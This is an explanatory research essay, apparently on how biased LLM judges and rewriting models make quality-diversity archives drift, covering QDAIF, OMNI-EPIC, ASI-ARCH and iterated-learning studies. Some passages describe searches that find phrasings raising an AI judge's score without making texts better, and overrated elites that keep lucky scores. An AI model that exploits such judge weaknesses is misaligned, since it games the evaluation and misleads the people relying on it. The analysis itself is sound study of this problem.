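If one standard deviation of length in an archive means 15% more words, Llama's length bias of about 0.11 would raise the average from 300 words to about 550 over 50 generations.

Choosing the best item from one large batch shifts the trait much less than repeated selection does. The 50 generations involve 5,000 scored candidates. If the judge instead scores 5,000 first-generation candidates and picks the best, the winner's score will be about 3.7 standard deviations above average, but its trait will be only about 0.26 above average. The judge can only choose from what that batch contains, whereas over 50 generations the writer keeps producing new variation around an average that has already moved.

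The speed of drift also depends on the share of candidates the judge rejects. In the OMNI-EPIC run described earlier, the judge rejected one task in 23. Removing the lowest-scoring 1/23 of candidates gives a selection intensity of about 0.10, so the trait would move about 0.005 standard deviations per generation, a fifteenth of the speed in the main example. A strict judge with a small bias can cause more drift than a lenient judge with a large one. The calculation also assumes that the judge ranks all candidates together, whereas in a gridded archive each new candidate competes only within its own cell.

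The trait can rise without any bias, too. If long stories tend to be better, a judge that rewards only quality will also select for length. In the model, a correlation of 0.1 between quality and trait moves the trait by 0.079 standard deviations per generation even when *b* is zero. Frank describes how to separate the two effects with a regression of fitness on both characteristics. If *y* is quality, the covariance splits into

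Cov(*w*, *z*) = β₁Var(*z*) + β₂Cov(*y*, *z*)

where β₁ is the effect of the trait on fitness at fixed quality, β₂ is the effect of quality at a fixed trait value, and Var is the variance. Only the part with β₁ can be judge bias. The split depends on a good measure of quality, for the same reason as in the regressions of the previous section.

### Random drift and a coin-flip control

The average trait also moves by chance, because the parents are only 20 of the 100 candidates and even an unbiased judge will sometimes pick 20 that are unusually long on average. In the worked example, chance typically moves the average by about 0.17 standard deviations per generation, about twice as much as the bias does, so nobody could detect the bias from the average after one generation.

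But random steps often cancel each other. After *t* generations, random steps of typical size *s* move the average a typical distance of *s*√*t*, while steps of size *R* in a constant direction move it *Rt*. With the numbers above, the two distances are equal after about 5 generations, and the biased movement is twice as large after about 19. After 50 generations, the bias has moved the average by 4 standard deviations, while random drift has typically moved it by 1.2.

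Sidorov, Hawkins and colleagues (2014), in *µµµTunes*, ran an experiment that resembles the worked example, with people in place of the judge. They started with 100 random melodies in which each note differed from the previous one by a random interval with a standard deviation of 7 semitones. These melodies illustrate the square-root rule. After 15 steps, the last note was typically 7 × √15 ≈ 27 semitones from the first, before the program folded the notes into a narrower range. Fifteen steps of 7 semitones in the same direction would have covered 105 semitones.

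Visitors to a website listened to two melodies at a time and picked the one they preferred. The program used these votes to estimate a ranking of the population, bred pairs from the top 20%, and replaced the bottom 20% with their offspring. Each generation therefore involved less turnover than in the worked example. About 7,000 votes produced 45 generations. A control run started from the same population but used coin flips instead of votes.

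Compared with the control run, which had no selection, the melodies became simpler and the rhythms more varied. Sidorov and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is high when the next interval or note length is hard to predict. Rhythmic entropy changed in the control run too, because a flaw in the crossover step could cut notes in two, which changed the mix of note lengths. Without the control, this effect would have looked like the listeners' taste. With only one control run, though, it is hard to say how much the melodies might have changed through random drift alone.

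### Rewriting that pulls the trait back

With a heritability of 0.8, offspring end up 20% closer to the average than their parents. The worked example uses the current generation's average, which rises as selection goes on. A language model that rewrites stories may instead pull them toward a fixed length typical of that model.

In the four-story example, the difference doesn't affect the first generation. If the model's preferred length is 350 words, the average rises from 350 to 390 either way. Suppose the judge again picks parents that are 50 words longer than average, at 440. If offspring return 20% of the way to the current average, they have 390 + 0.8 × 50 = 430 words. If they return 20% of the way to 350, they have 350 + 0.8 × 90 = 422. The average keeps rising by 40 words per generation in the first case, but in the second the gains shrink and the average levels off at 550 words,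 where rewriting removes as many words as selection adds.

If each rewrite returns the trait a share *r* of the way to a fixed value, the average stops at a distance of *S*(1 − *r*)/*r* from that value, where *S* is the selection differential. In the worked example, *S* is 0.099, so a return of 20% gives a distance of about 0.4 standard deviations. The same judge moves the trait by 4 standard deviations in 50 generations if the writer's reference point moves, but by only 0.4 in total if it stays fixed.

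| Share of the distance returned in each rewrite | Where the trait stops, in standard deviations from the writer's preferred value | Generations needed to come 90% of the way from there |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 45 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 22 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 11 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 4 |

The writer's preferred value can be far from where the archive started. If it lies 2 standard deviations above the starting average, a 20% return will take the archive to 2.4, and the judge accounts for only 0.4 of that. Experiments on rewriting can measure how strongly real models pull text back, and toward what.

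Selection can also continue after an average has stopped changing. In *Is information a selectable trait?*, Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014) measured both parts of the Price equation in populations of small computer programs that copy themselves with random errors. They tracked three characteristics over 14,000 generations. The amount of useful information in a program was under strong selection, but most copying errors reduced it, so the two parts had opposite signs and largely canceled. For a neutral marker, which had no effect on reproduction, there was almost no movement in either part.

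Selection weakly favored shorter programs on average, while copying tended to make programs longer, probably because the settings made insertions ten times as common as deletions. The same combination could occur in an archive if the writer tends to add words and the judge slightly prefers short texts. Someone who looked only at the average length would underestimate both effects.

DarwinTunes, a larger experiment with music, shows how this can stop a long run. In *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) evolved a population of short audio loops for 2,513 generations using ratings from 6,931 listeners. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, listeners rated the 100 loops in each generation on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". The program combined the code of highly rated loops, added random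 mutations, and discarded the parents.

The loops started as noise and soon turned into something like electronic dance music. The researchers later asked listeners to rate loops from different generations side by side. Average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then leveled off. The clarity of the chords and the complexity of the rhythm leveled off at about the same time. In control populations without selection, both traits stayed low.

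The loops plateaued before reaching the combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity that MacCallum and colleagues estimated would be most appealing. Using the Price equation, they found that the main cause was a decline in the fidelity of transmission. Listeners still preferred some loops to others, but the offspring were too different from their parents to keep what the listeners liked. Scientific American gives two likely reasons: mixing two parents can separate pieces of code that work well together, and a pleasing structure may be more easily damaged by a random change.

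This plateau is weak evidence that drift in length or elaborateness would stop for the same reason. A random change to a piece of code can easily ruin a chord, but a language model can change most of a story's sentences and leave its length nearly the same. A trait that survives rewriting better than quality does could keep responding to selection after quality levels off. DarwinTunes can't test that, because the listeners' taste both drove selection and defined quality. It shows that many small preferences can add up to a large change, but not whether those preferences were biased.

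*Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution* (Claidière, Kirby and Sperber, 2012), a reply to the DarwinTunes study, raises a different objection. In DarwinTunes, the changes between generations were random, so any direction had to come from listeners' selection. But people who pass on songs or stories change them often, and in preferred directions. The more frequent and directed these changes are, the less the outcome depends on selection. The reply cites experiments in which each person learned an artificial language from the previous learner's output. The languages acquired basic properties of real ones, although no one selected among them.

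The objection is fairly strong when a language model writes the archive's variants. The model's edits aren't random, so E(Δ*z*) may not be close to zero. If the stories in the archive get longer, those edits could account for all of the increase, even when the judge has a known preference for length.

### When progress stalls

The worked example makes the idealized assumption that the variance of quality and trait stays constant. Under that assumption, quality would rise by about 40 standard deviations in 50 generations. The calculation also gives implausible results for strong biases. In an archive where one standard deviation means 50% more words, Llama's bias was about 0.32, and the same calculation would increase the average length from 300 words to about 45,000.

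Breeders also struggle to make long forecasts. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, says that the variances of the starting population are usually enough to predict a few generations, but have essentially no predictive power in the long term. Physical limits also restrict how far a trait can change. In a long corn experiment described in Macmillan's *Predicting the Response to Selection*, selection for high oil content raised it to about 20%, while selection for low oil content reached a floor near zero. Story length is similarly limited to between zero words and the model's maximum output.

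Stories in an archive may stop varying in quality before they stop varying in the trait. Once the archive is full of good stories, it is hard to write a better one but still easy to write a longer one. In the scoring model, each component responds to selection in proportion to its weight in the score times its variance. At the start, this product is 1 × 1 for quality and 0.1 × 1 for the trait, so quality moves ten times as fast. If the variance of quality falls to 0.009 while the variances of the trait and the noise stay the same, the products become 0.009 and 0.1, and the trait moves about 11 times as fast as quality.

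The trait also rises slightly faster, at 0.11 standard deviations per generation instead of 0.079, because quality now varies too little to affect the score much. Over 50 generations, the trait would rise by about 5.5 of its standard deviations and quality by 0.5 of its initial standard deviations. The two rise at the same rate when the variance of quality is 0.1. So the same judge can select mostly for quality early in a run and mostly for the trait later, without any change in its bias. Quality then levels off, or falls if increases in the trait eventually harm it.

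This result holds only while the trait varies among the stories in the archive. If the variance of both the trait and quality falls to 0.009, for example because every story descends from the same one, quality still changes ten times as fast as the trait, but both almost stop changing.

A judge can also gain influence while real progress continues, if the other parts of the score have a ceiling. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-ARCH, a system in which language models design new neural networks. It searched for better versions of linear attention, a cheaper form of the mechanism that language models use to relate the words in a text. In 1,773 experiments, the system wrote a design, trained a small network with it and scored the result:

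fitness = ⅓ [σ(improvement in training loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's score]

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 1. The judge, a language model, scores each design for qualities such as novelty, elegance, complexity and efficiency, and the system rescales the score to between 0 and 1. The system keeps the 50 designs with the highest fitness. The writing model produces each new design by modifying one of the top ten, using four of the other 40 as examples.

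Average fitness in this pool rose quickly for about 400 experiments and slowed after about 900. The networks kept improving, with lower loss and higher benchmark scores, but the sigmoid turned these gains into ever smaller differences in fitness. The slope of a standard sigmoid is 0.25 in the middle and about 0.05 where its value is 0.95, so the same gain counts a fifth as much there. The judge's score doesn't pass through the sigmoid, and Xu and colleagues say its relative influence therefore grew late in the search. They intended this to keep any one metric from dominating and to encourage more refined and varied designs. As evidence, they point out that the judge's score rose throughout the run.

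That rise would be expected whether or not the judge was biased, since the system selected for the score from the start. Separating the two explanations would take a second run without the judge's score, or a separate assessment of designs that perform equally well. The other evidence about how elaborate the designs became is mixed. Most candidates stayed in the lower range of parameter counts throughout, so the networks didn't just get bigger. But the strongest designs commonly used several auxiliary paths with adaptive routing between them, and in a larger-scale test, the five finalists needed 1.4 to 2 times as much memory as the baseline. The judge may have favored such designs, the writing model may tend to propose them, or they may perform better.

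Two features of the search also limited how far a bias could accumulate. First, the judge's score has a ceiling, so selection pressure from it would weaken as more designs reached the maximum. Second, the late search mostly branched out from older designs rather than building long chains of new ones. Among the top 105 designs, about 78% of those found after experiment 900 had a parent from the first 900. This matters because a bias accumulates along lines of descent, and 1,773 experiments can contain far fewer generations than that.

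## How the archive's rules change the drift

In the worked example, all the candidates in a generation compete with each other, and the losers leave no offspring. Archives have less strict rules, because their purpose is to keep items that differ. An archive that deliberately keeps some short, plain items can't become uniformly long or ornate. But archives only preserve differences in the characteristics their rules cover, so the items can still drift if the judge's bias concerns a different characteristic.

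The table compares three archive rules under the same conditions as the worked example, with a judge bias of 0.1 and 5,000 candidates. The numbers are rough, and their derivations follow.

| Rule | What a new item has to beat | Movement of a trait the rule measures | Movement of a trait the rule ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 100 cells | The elite in its own cell | Less than the width of a cell | About 2 standard deviations |
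| Entry filter that removes nothing | A cutoff | Depends on what counts as novel | About 0.4 standard deviations |
| Fixed-size pool of top scorers | The worst item in the pool | None measured, since only the score counts | About 4 standard deviations |

### Grids

Suppose a grid sorts stories of 200 to 600 words by length into 20 cells, each 20 words wide. A 590-word story competes only with stories of 580 to 600 words, so a judge that prefers long stories can't use it to replace a 210-word one. Once every cell is full, the average length is about 400 words. Even if every elite reached the top of its cell, the average would rise by only 10 words. But if the top cell has no upper limit, such as "580 words or more", its elite can keep getting longer.

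If the grid sorts the stories by genre instead, length can increase in every cell at once, because every duel between a newcomer and an elite is biased toward the longer story. Picking the better of two items has a selection intensity of 0.56, compared with 1.40 for picking the top 20%. With a bias of 0.1, one duel in every cell raises the average length by 0.56 × 0.07 ≈ 0.04 standard deviations. If the 5,000 newcomers spread evenly over 100 cells, each cell has 50 duels, which together raise the average by about 2 standard deviations. This assumes that newcomers match the archive's average, that the variance stays constant and that the judge scores both items afresh in every duel. The last assumption is wrong for MAP-Elites and makes the estimate too high, as explained below.

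An axis can partly restrain traits tied to it. QDAIF's poetry archive sorts poems by genre and tone, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports that higher-rated hymns, limericks, ballads and sonnets tended to be longer. Among the printed examples, a limerick rated 7 out of 10 has the usual five lines, while one rated 9 has 25. Two haikus, also rated 7 and 9, both have three lines. The genre cells therefore seem to restrain length only where the genre itself does. These are a few chosen examples, and the higher-rated poems generally fit their genres better in other ways too, although the 25-line limerick seems to be an exception.

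The poetry judge gives whole-number ratings, and the program settles ties by a coin flip. This weakens a small bias but doesn't remove it, because a small bonus sometimes lifts a poem to the next whole number.

Plots and sentence patterns can also spread across a grid. One QDAIF test divided the range from horror to romance into 20 equal cells. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* prints the elites from five of those cells, taken late in the run. In four of them, a spy breaks into a wealthy politician's home, steals some jewels, and comes back days later for the money in the safe. All four scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1. In a similar grid for opinions about vegetables, each of the five printed elites is one sentence repeated three times with small changes.

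We can't tell from these examples what caused the spread. The judge of the opinions only had to decide whether a text was on topic, so it didn't penalize repetition. The model that wrote the texts may simply have tended to repeat itself.

Choosing a different axis can also have side effects. The QDAIF paper reports one run on each of five other axes for the stories. One axis ranged from a heroic spy to a heroic politician. The search filled all 20 cells and reached a quality-diversity score (the sum of the best quality score in each cell) of 19.6 out of 20. Yet many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected the interaction between the two characters, and some left the other character out. Although the judge's question specified a story with both characters, a story without a spy still scored 0.81.

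### Entry filters

OMNI-EPIC never removes a task from its archive. Faldor and colleagues compare this to research, where a new idea that differs enough from the existing literature joins it and becomes material for later work. A biased filter can't remove the simple tasks already in such an archive, but it can change the mix of tasks that are added. The writing model's examples come from the archive, so if more of the archive is elaborate, the model is given elaborate examples more often.

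The old items slow this feedback down. Suppose new proposals match the archive's current average and the judge admits the top 20%. On average, an admitted item then has 0.099 standard deviations more of the trait than the archive, the same selection differential, *S*, as in the worked example. But one item added to an archive of *n* items moves the average by only about 0.099/*n*. Adding up these steps gives

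shift ≈ *S* × ln(final size / starting size)

If 1,000 of the 5,000 candidates join an archive of 20, the average rises by 0.099 × ln(1,020/20) ≈ 0.39 standard deviations, about a tenth of the movement in the worked example. Each further doubling of the archive adds about 0.07. If the filter rejects only one task in 23, as in the OMNI-EPIC run described earlier, the 5,000 proposals would move the average by about 0.04.

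This protection depends on drawing parents from the whole archive. If the program favored recent or high-scoring items, the old items would still be in the archive but have little influence on new ones.

A bias toward certain kinds of task can build up in a similar way. For example, an archive might start with 10 tasks on familiar themes and 10 on unusual ones, with each new task keeping the theme of the task it came from. Suppose the judge admits 90% of the familiar proposals and 80% of the unusual ones. At first, familiar tasks make up 53% of admissions. Their share then grows because they also supply more of the examples, and by the time the archive holds 1,000 tasks, about 61% are familiar. Chance has an effect of similar size, since even with an unbiased judge, the early draws would typically leave the share about 11 percentage points above or below one half.

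OMNI-EPIC's demand for novelty may work against a preference for the familiar, because each task in the archive about kicking a ball makes it harder for another one to seem new. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) studied a related effect in a toy problem without a judge. The search had to explore a spiral, and it rewarded each item for being far from its nearest neighbors. Both the mutations and the distance measure pushed the search outward. Without an archive, a population of 30 failed to cover the spiral in 1,000 generations unless the researchers corrected both biases.

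With an unlimited archive, the search covered the spiral despite the biases. The population first moved outward. As the archive filled with items from the outer part, the inner part became relatively novel, and the population moved back. These swings gradually died down. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 items were too small for this to work, and covering the spiral consistently required more than 1,000 items. Simple grids also failed to cover the spiral in the time allowed.

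This is encouraging for large archives that remove nothing, but the conditions in Salehi and colleagues' problem were favorable. The novelty score depended directly on position along the spiral, and the spiral had an end. A judge that compares tasks by theme may not detect that they are all becoming more elaborate. It may even rate a task as new because the task is more elaborate. If the archive already has the simple ball-kicking tasks, a task with two balls and a moving goal can still pass as novel.

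A fixed quality cutoff also limits drift. In some of QDAIF's control runs, a text could serve as an example only if it differed enough from earlier texts and scored at least 0.8 for quality. Once most new texts clear that cutoff, the judge rejects few of them and its bias has little effect. In a grid, by contrast, a cell's cutoff rises each time a higher-scoring text replaces the current one.

### Pools of top scorers

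A pool that keeps only the highest scorers restrains drift the least. A long romance can displace a short horror story, and the pool has no cell reserved for the best plain item. The worked example, which drifts 4 standard deviations in 50 generations, follows nearly the same rule, except that a real pool also keeps old items until something outscores them. ASI-ARCH, the neural-network search described earlier, uses a pool of this kind that holds up to 50 designs.

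*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* includes a control that kept the 100 texts with the highest quality scores and drew its examples from them. The early texts were varied, while later ones scored higher but tended to share phrases and writing styles. Readers rated five opinions from one run of this control. The opinion with the highest model score, 0.995, expresses a dislike of vegetables in four of its five sentences, and it got the lowest reader rating, 2.5 out of 5.

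This convergence can happen without a bias, because a pool can fill up with relatives of whichever text gets ahead early. That text may be different in every run. If separate runs all moved toward longer texts, the likely cause would be the judge or the writer.

The difference between 2 and 4 standard deviations in the table comes from how strict the selection is. A grid can be stricter than a pool, and then it drifts more on a trait that it ignores. QDAIF's main runs generated 2,000 texts for 20 cells, so each cell's elite was the best of about 100 texts if they spread evenly. The control pool kept the best 100 of 2,000, or one in 20.

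### Why overrated elites stay

MAP-Elites scores each item once and keeps that score. Flageat and Cully (2020) point out in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* that when scores are noisy, a mediocre item can get a high score by luck. The program then keeps that item, and later items may never replace it.

The scoring model gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose 100 stories from the original population compete for one cell. The winner will score about 3.6 points above average. Since quality and noise vary equally in the model, about half of that lead, or 1.8 points, is luck. A newcomer of the same quality has to be at least as lucky to replace it, which happens about 4% of the time. Even a newcomer that is a full point better wins only about 22% of the time. If the judge scored both stories again, these chances would be 50% and 76%.

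Overrated elites slow both improvement and drift, because newcomers rarely replace them. They also make a run look more successful than it is. A cell's recorded score never falls, so it can rise through luck alone while the actual quality stays the same.

Offspring inherit some of an elite's quality and traits, but usually not its luck with the judge. The exception is luck that comes from the wording. If the judge overrates a certain phrase and the writer copies it from the examples, the offspring get the same bonus. The phrase can then spread through the archive like any other trait the judge prefers.

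Scoring each item *N* times and averaging the results divides the standard deviation of the noise by √*N*, but only if the noise changes independently from one scoring to the next. QDAIF calculates quality from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", so repeating a question about the same text should give essentially the same score. Averaging also does not reduce bias.

Flageat and Cully changed the replacement rule instead. In their version, a cell holds up to 50 items, and once it is full, each newcomer replaces one of them at random, so an item with a lucky score can't stay forever. High scorers in a cell are still more likely to become parents, so a biased score would influence the search through the choice of parents rather than through survival.

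### When one model scores and sorts

Sorting errors can also distort a grid. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020) tested this with controllers for groups of robots. Fitness had no noise in these experiments, but the three behavior measures that determined each controller's cell did. With one evaluation per controller, the archive held 2,937 solutions. After 100 new evaluations of each, 700 remained. Many of the others had presumably entered empty cells by mistake and belonged in cells with better occupants.

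When the same model scores and sorts stories, a single bias can cause errors in both. Suppose the model treats flowery language as a sign of both romance and quality. It will then place flowery horror stories closer to the romance end of the grid, where they will score well against plainly written romances. The grid will appear to cover the whole range, but some of its romance cells will contain stories that are merely flowery. An axis limits drift in the model's estimate of a trait, but it limits drift in the trait itself only if that estimate is good.

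QDAIF's poetry runs may contain cases of this. GPT-4 did not always assign a poem to the genre it had been asked to write. Several poems in the hymn cells had five-line verses because the program had requested limericks. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests that GPT-4 classified them as hymns because they had religious imagery and several verses.

Cell boundaries also affect selection. With cells of equal width, most opinions fell at the two ends of the sentiment scale, and the middle cell stayed empty. An elite in a crowded cell has had to outscore many more rivals than one in a sparse cell, so the judge's bias has had more chances to influence which text is kept. Narrower cells at the ends spread the opinions more evenly, but the same change made the distribution less even for story genre.

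Another test of QDAIF replaced the judge with an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that their meanings can be compared. This version scored quality by how close a text was to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and sentiment by how close it was to positive and negative versions of that phrase. The highest-scoring texts ended up very similar to the phrase itself. Readers gave the four sets of texts from these runs average ratings between 1.3 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 1.7 to 4.3 for the corresponding sets from runs with a judge.

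### What readers thought of QDAIF's archives

These ratings come from a human study that QDAIF's designers ran in 2023. It covered 28 experiments, including the four with the embedding model. From each experiment, the designers took five texts spread across the range of sentiment, genre or ending. Six people rated the texts blind, with two people reading each text, for a total of 280 assessments. They rated quality from 1 to 5, considering flow, plot, repetition and relevance to the topic, and put each text into one of three categories, such as positive, negative or neutral.

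The model sorted texts about as reliably as a person did. It agreed with an individual reader 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same category, the model matched it 82% of the time, or 95% when that category wasn't the neutral one.

Quality was more subjective, and the two readers' ratings differed by 0.9 points on average. Readers generally gave higher ratings to texts with higher model scores, but this pattern did not hold for model scores between 0.995 and 1. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests that the search may have found attributes or phrasings that raise the score without making a text better.

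Noisy ratings could explain part of the breakdown, since they make a relationship hard to detect within such a narrow band of scores. But the band matters for drift because a text that scores 0.997 replaces an elite that scores 0.996. Late in a run, selection may therefore depend largely on differences that readers don't care about.

The study also compared QDAIF with simpler methods. All of them show the writing model example texts, but they choose the examples differently. The human quality-diversity score is the sum of the average ratings for each category that readers found in a set, divided by the maximum. The figures are averages over opinions, stories sorted by genre and stories sorted by ending.

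| Method | Examples shown to the writer | Readers' quality rating (1–5) | Human quality-diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Three handwritten texts in a fixed order | 4.133 | 0.767 |
| Shuffled prompt | The same three texts in varying order | 3.500 | 0.696 |
| Unfiltered collection | Any text generated so far | 3.300 | 0.606 |
| Pool of top scorers | Texts from the 100 with the highest scores | 3.533 | 0.650 |
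| QDAIF, seeded | Elites from a grid started with the handwritten texts | 3.900 | 0.772 |
| QDAIF, unseeded | Elites from a grid started without handwritten texts | 2.233 | 0.383 |

The fixed prompt uses no archive or selection, yet it had the highest average quality. Its lead over seeded QDAIF comes entirely from the opinions, where it scored 5.0 against 3.2. QDAIF scored higher on stories sorted by genre (3.7 to 3.4) and by ending (4.8 to 4.0).

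The judge's instructions may explain this pattern. For stories, they mentioned good flow, an interesting plot and no repetition, but for opinions they mentioned only relevance to the topic. QDAIF's opinions often repeated phrases, as we would expect if the search neglected qualities the instructions left out. However, each average for a single type of text is based on only five texts. The overall averages are also uncertain. If ratings typically vary by about a point between texts, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 0.37, larger than the 0.23 gap between the fixed prompt and QDAIF.

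Seeding has a much larger effect. By the model's own scores, the seeded and unseeded grids had similar quality-diversity, but human readers scored the unseeded grids about half as high as the seeded ones. With QDAIF's usual variation operator, every unseeded opinion piece that readers saw contained leftover prompt text such as "Here is a random opinion piece". Some unseeded stories contained misplaced titles, even though the judge's instructions listed titles as undesirable.

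This shows that many rounds of selection by the judge can fail to remove flaws that readers dislike. It isn't clear evidence of drift, since the early texts often had such flaws. A variation operator that changed one example at a time, instead of all of them, raised the unseeded human quality-diversity score from 0.383 to 0.540. With this operator, the unseeded opinions contained no leftover prompt text and were rated 4.3, higher than any other set of QDAIF opinions in the comparison.

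The study has other limits. The readers were co-authors and selected colleagues. The writer model had 13 billion parameters and the judge 70 billion, and both are now old. Most importantly for drift, the readers saw only texts from the end of each run, and no one tracked a trait such as length over time.

No published experiment appears to have used the same judge under different archive rules and followed a trait over many generations. In Faldor and colleagues' study, 50 participants checked whether robots had completed their tasks, which doesn't test whether the judge's preferences changed the archive. In ASI-ARCH, the judge's score rose during the search, but there was no comparison run without the judge.

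## Drift that comes from the model writing the variants

An archive can drift even when its judge has no bias, because every new item comes from the model that writes the variants. If that model tends to make plain stories slightly more ornate, the changes can add up over generations just as a judge's bias does.

### Iterated learning

Researchers who study language evolution have a theory of this process called *iterated learning*, in which each person learns a language from the previous learner's speech, then produces the speech the next person learns from. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends up in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. Nobody in the chain selects among languages, so any lasting change comes from learning itself.

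In the simplest case, every story is either plain or ornate. Suppose that in each generation the model turns 3% of plain stories into ornate ones and 1% of ornate stories into plain ones. The two flows balance when 75% of stories are ornate, since 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The gap between the archive's current share of ornate stories and 75% shrinks by 3% + 1% = 4% each generation. An archive that starts with only plain stories would therefore be about 65% ornate after 50 generations, even though the model keeps the style of nearly every story it rewrites.

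This result holds only if the chain can get from any form to any other. If rewriting never changes two of the forms, the chain gets stuck in one of them, and the starting point affects which one.

Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner has a *prior*, the probability it gives to each language before hearing any speech, and updates it on what it hears. If learners then pick a language at random according to these updated probabilities, the share of learners speaking each language converges to the prior. With a prior of 60% for language A, 60% of learners eventually speak A. The influence of the first speaker's language fades along the chain, while the prior acts on every learner. The chain doesn't amplify a weak bias in this case, but the final mix of languages still depends on that bias and not on the language the first speaker used.

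If learners always choose the most probable language, a weak bias can produce a strong pattern. Suppose each learner hears one sentence from a speaker of language A or B. Half the sentences fit both languages equally well, and the rest indicate the speaker's language correctly 95% of the time. After an uninformative sentence, a learner with a 60% prior for A always chooses A. Someone who learns from a B speaker therefore acquires A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5%, while someone who learns from an A speaker acquires B with probability 2.5%. In the long run, 52.5/(52.5 + 2.5) ≈ 95% of learners speak A. A prior of 51% would give the same result. If only a tenth of the sentences were uninformative, 76% of learners would speak A.

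Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, show that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that the strength of a pattern may therefore not be evidence of the strength of the bias behind it. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths add that transmission can produce what look like adaptations without natural selection. In an archive, a trait can therefore look like the result of the judge's choices even when those choices had no effect on it.

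Experiments with people support the theory. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two iterated-learning studies with adults in which the first artificial language in each chain varied unpredictably. The variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

Ren and colleagues applied the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), their experiments relied on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The model writing the variants also learns in context when the archive shows it earlier items. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which iterated learning gradually amplified subtle biases in language models.

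Loosely, a model that samples its words at random is like the first kind of learner, and one that always picks the most likely word is like the second. *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024) used the second setting and passed invented words for groups of colored shapes between copies of Llama 3 70B. The vocabularies became easier for the model to learn, but some became degenerate, meaning that one word stood for several things. The resulting vocabularies suited the model better than they would suit a person who needed to tell the shapes apart.

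### Three hundred mutations without selection

A *neutral chain* shows how a model changes items when no judge selects among them. The model rewrites an item, the program accepts any valid result, and the model then rewrites that result. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran chains of 300 accepted mutations each. The items were short programs built from conditions, loops, sensor checks and a few actions, which steered an agent around a grid.

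At each step, the model received the current program, the rules of the programming language and a one-line instruction to change the program. If the result was invalid, the model had up to five attempts to repair it before a second model took over. Gurkan and colleagues counted the different programs and the different *skeletons* that each chain visited. A skeleton is a program's structure without the details. For example, "If there is a wall ahead, turn left" and "if there is a hazard on the right, move forward" have the same skeleton.

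The main experiment ran 150 chains with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 versions of the instruction and three starting programs. The median chain visited about 10 skeletons, and 87% of chains visited fewer than 20. Gurkan and colleagues also ran 150 chains with a classical mutation method that replaces a random part of the program with random code. Those chains visited about 143 skeletons on average, so the programming language allows far more variety than the model's chains showed.

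The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. Gurkan and colleagues repeated four of the prompts 30 times each from the same starting program, with these average results:

| Instruction asks for a program that | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| includes exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| has minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| has been slightly restructured | 44 | 16 |
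| has a small mutation applied | 52 | 1.7 |

The "exploratory" prompt did about as well as random mutation. Of the full set of 50 prompts, five produced more than 20 skeletons from all three starting programs, and all five asked for exploratory, creative or structural changes. But similar wordings could give very different results. From the smallest starting program, asking for "structural changes" produced 124 different programs, while asking for a change "to the existing structure" produced 28.

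Gurkan and colleagues also ran one chain for each combination of the four prompts and seven models, 28 in total. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as 6 programs and 1 skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited as many as 301 programs and 225 skeletons, and it kept exploring even with the prompts that had restricted Gemini the most. The two models tested both with and without reasoning explored more with it. Because no combination was repeated, the ranking of the models is uncertain.

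These counts alone don't show that the model writing the variants is biased toward a particular form. A count of 301 after 300 mutations must include the starting program, so a chain with only one skeleton kept its starting structure throughout, which is closer to perfect heritability than to drift. Other chains moved before settling, often into a loop between two programs. Some stayed in one region for dozens of steps and then jumped to another.

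The judge in an archive can't select a structure that the model writing the variants never produces. If that model only swaps details, it would also slow any drift in structure that the judge's bias might cause. Gurkan and colleagues used a single small programming language in their experiment. They didn't examine what the programs did when they ran, and two programs with the same skeleton can behave quite differently.

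### The telephone game

Chains that start from very different texts can show whether the model writing the variants pulls them toward a common form. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started with 20 human-written texts that varied widely in toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. A model rewrote each text, another copy of the model rewrote the result, and so on for 50 steps. Each chain used one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new text, or continue it. The experiment used six models and ran five chains for each combination of model, text and instruction, for a total of 1,800 chains.

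For each model, instruction and trait, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

*I* is the intercept and *s* is the slope. If *s* is 1, texts that started 100 words apart are still 100 words apart on average after 50 rewrites. If *s* is 0, the starting length makes no difference to the final length.

The *attractor* is the value that a chain would leave unchanged. Setting the final and initial values both to *A* gives *A* = *I* + *sA*, so its position is

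*A* = *I*/(1 − *s*)

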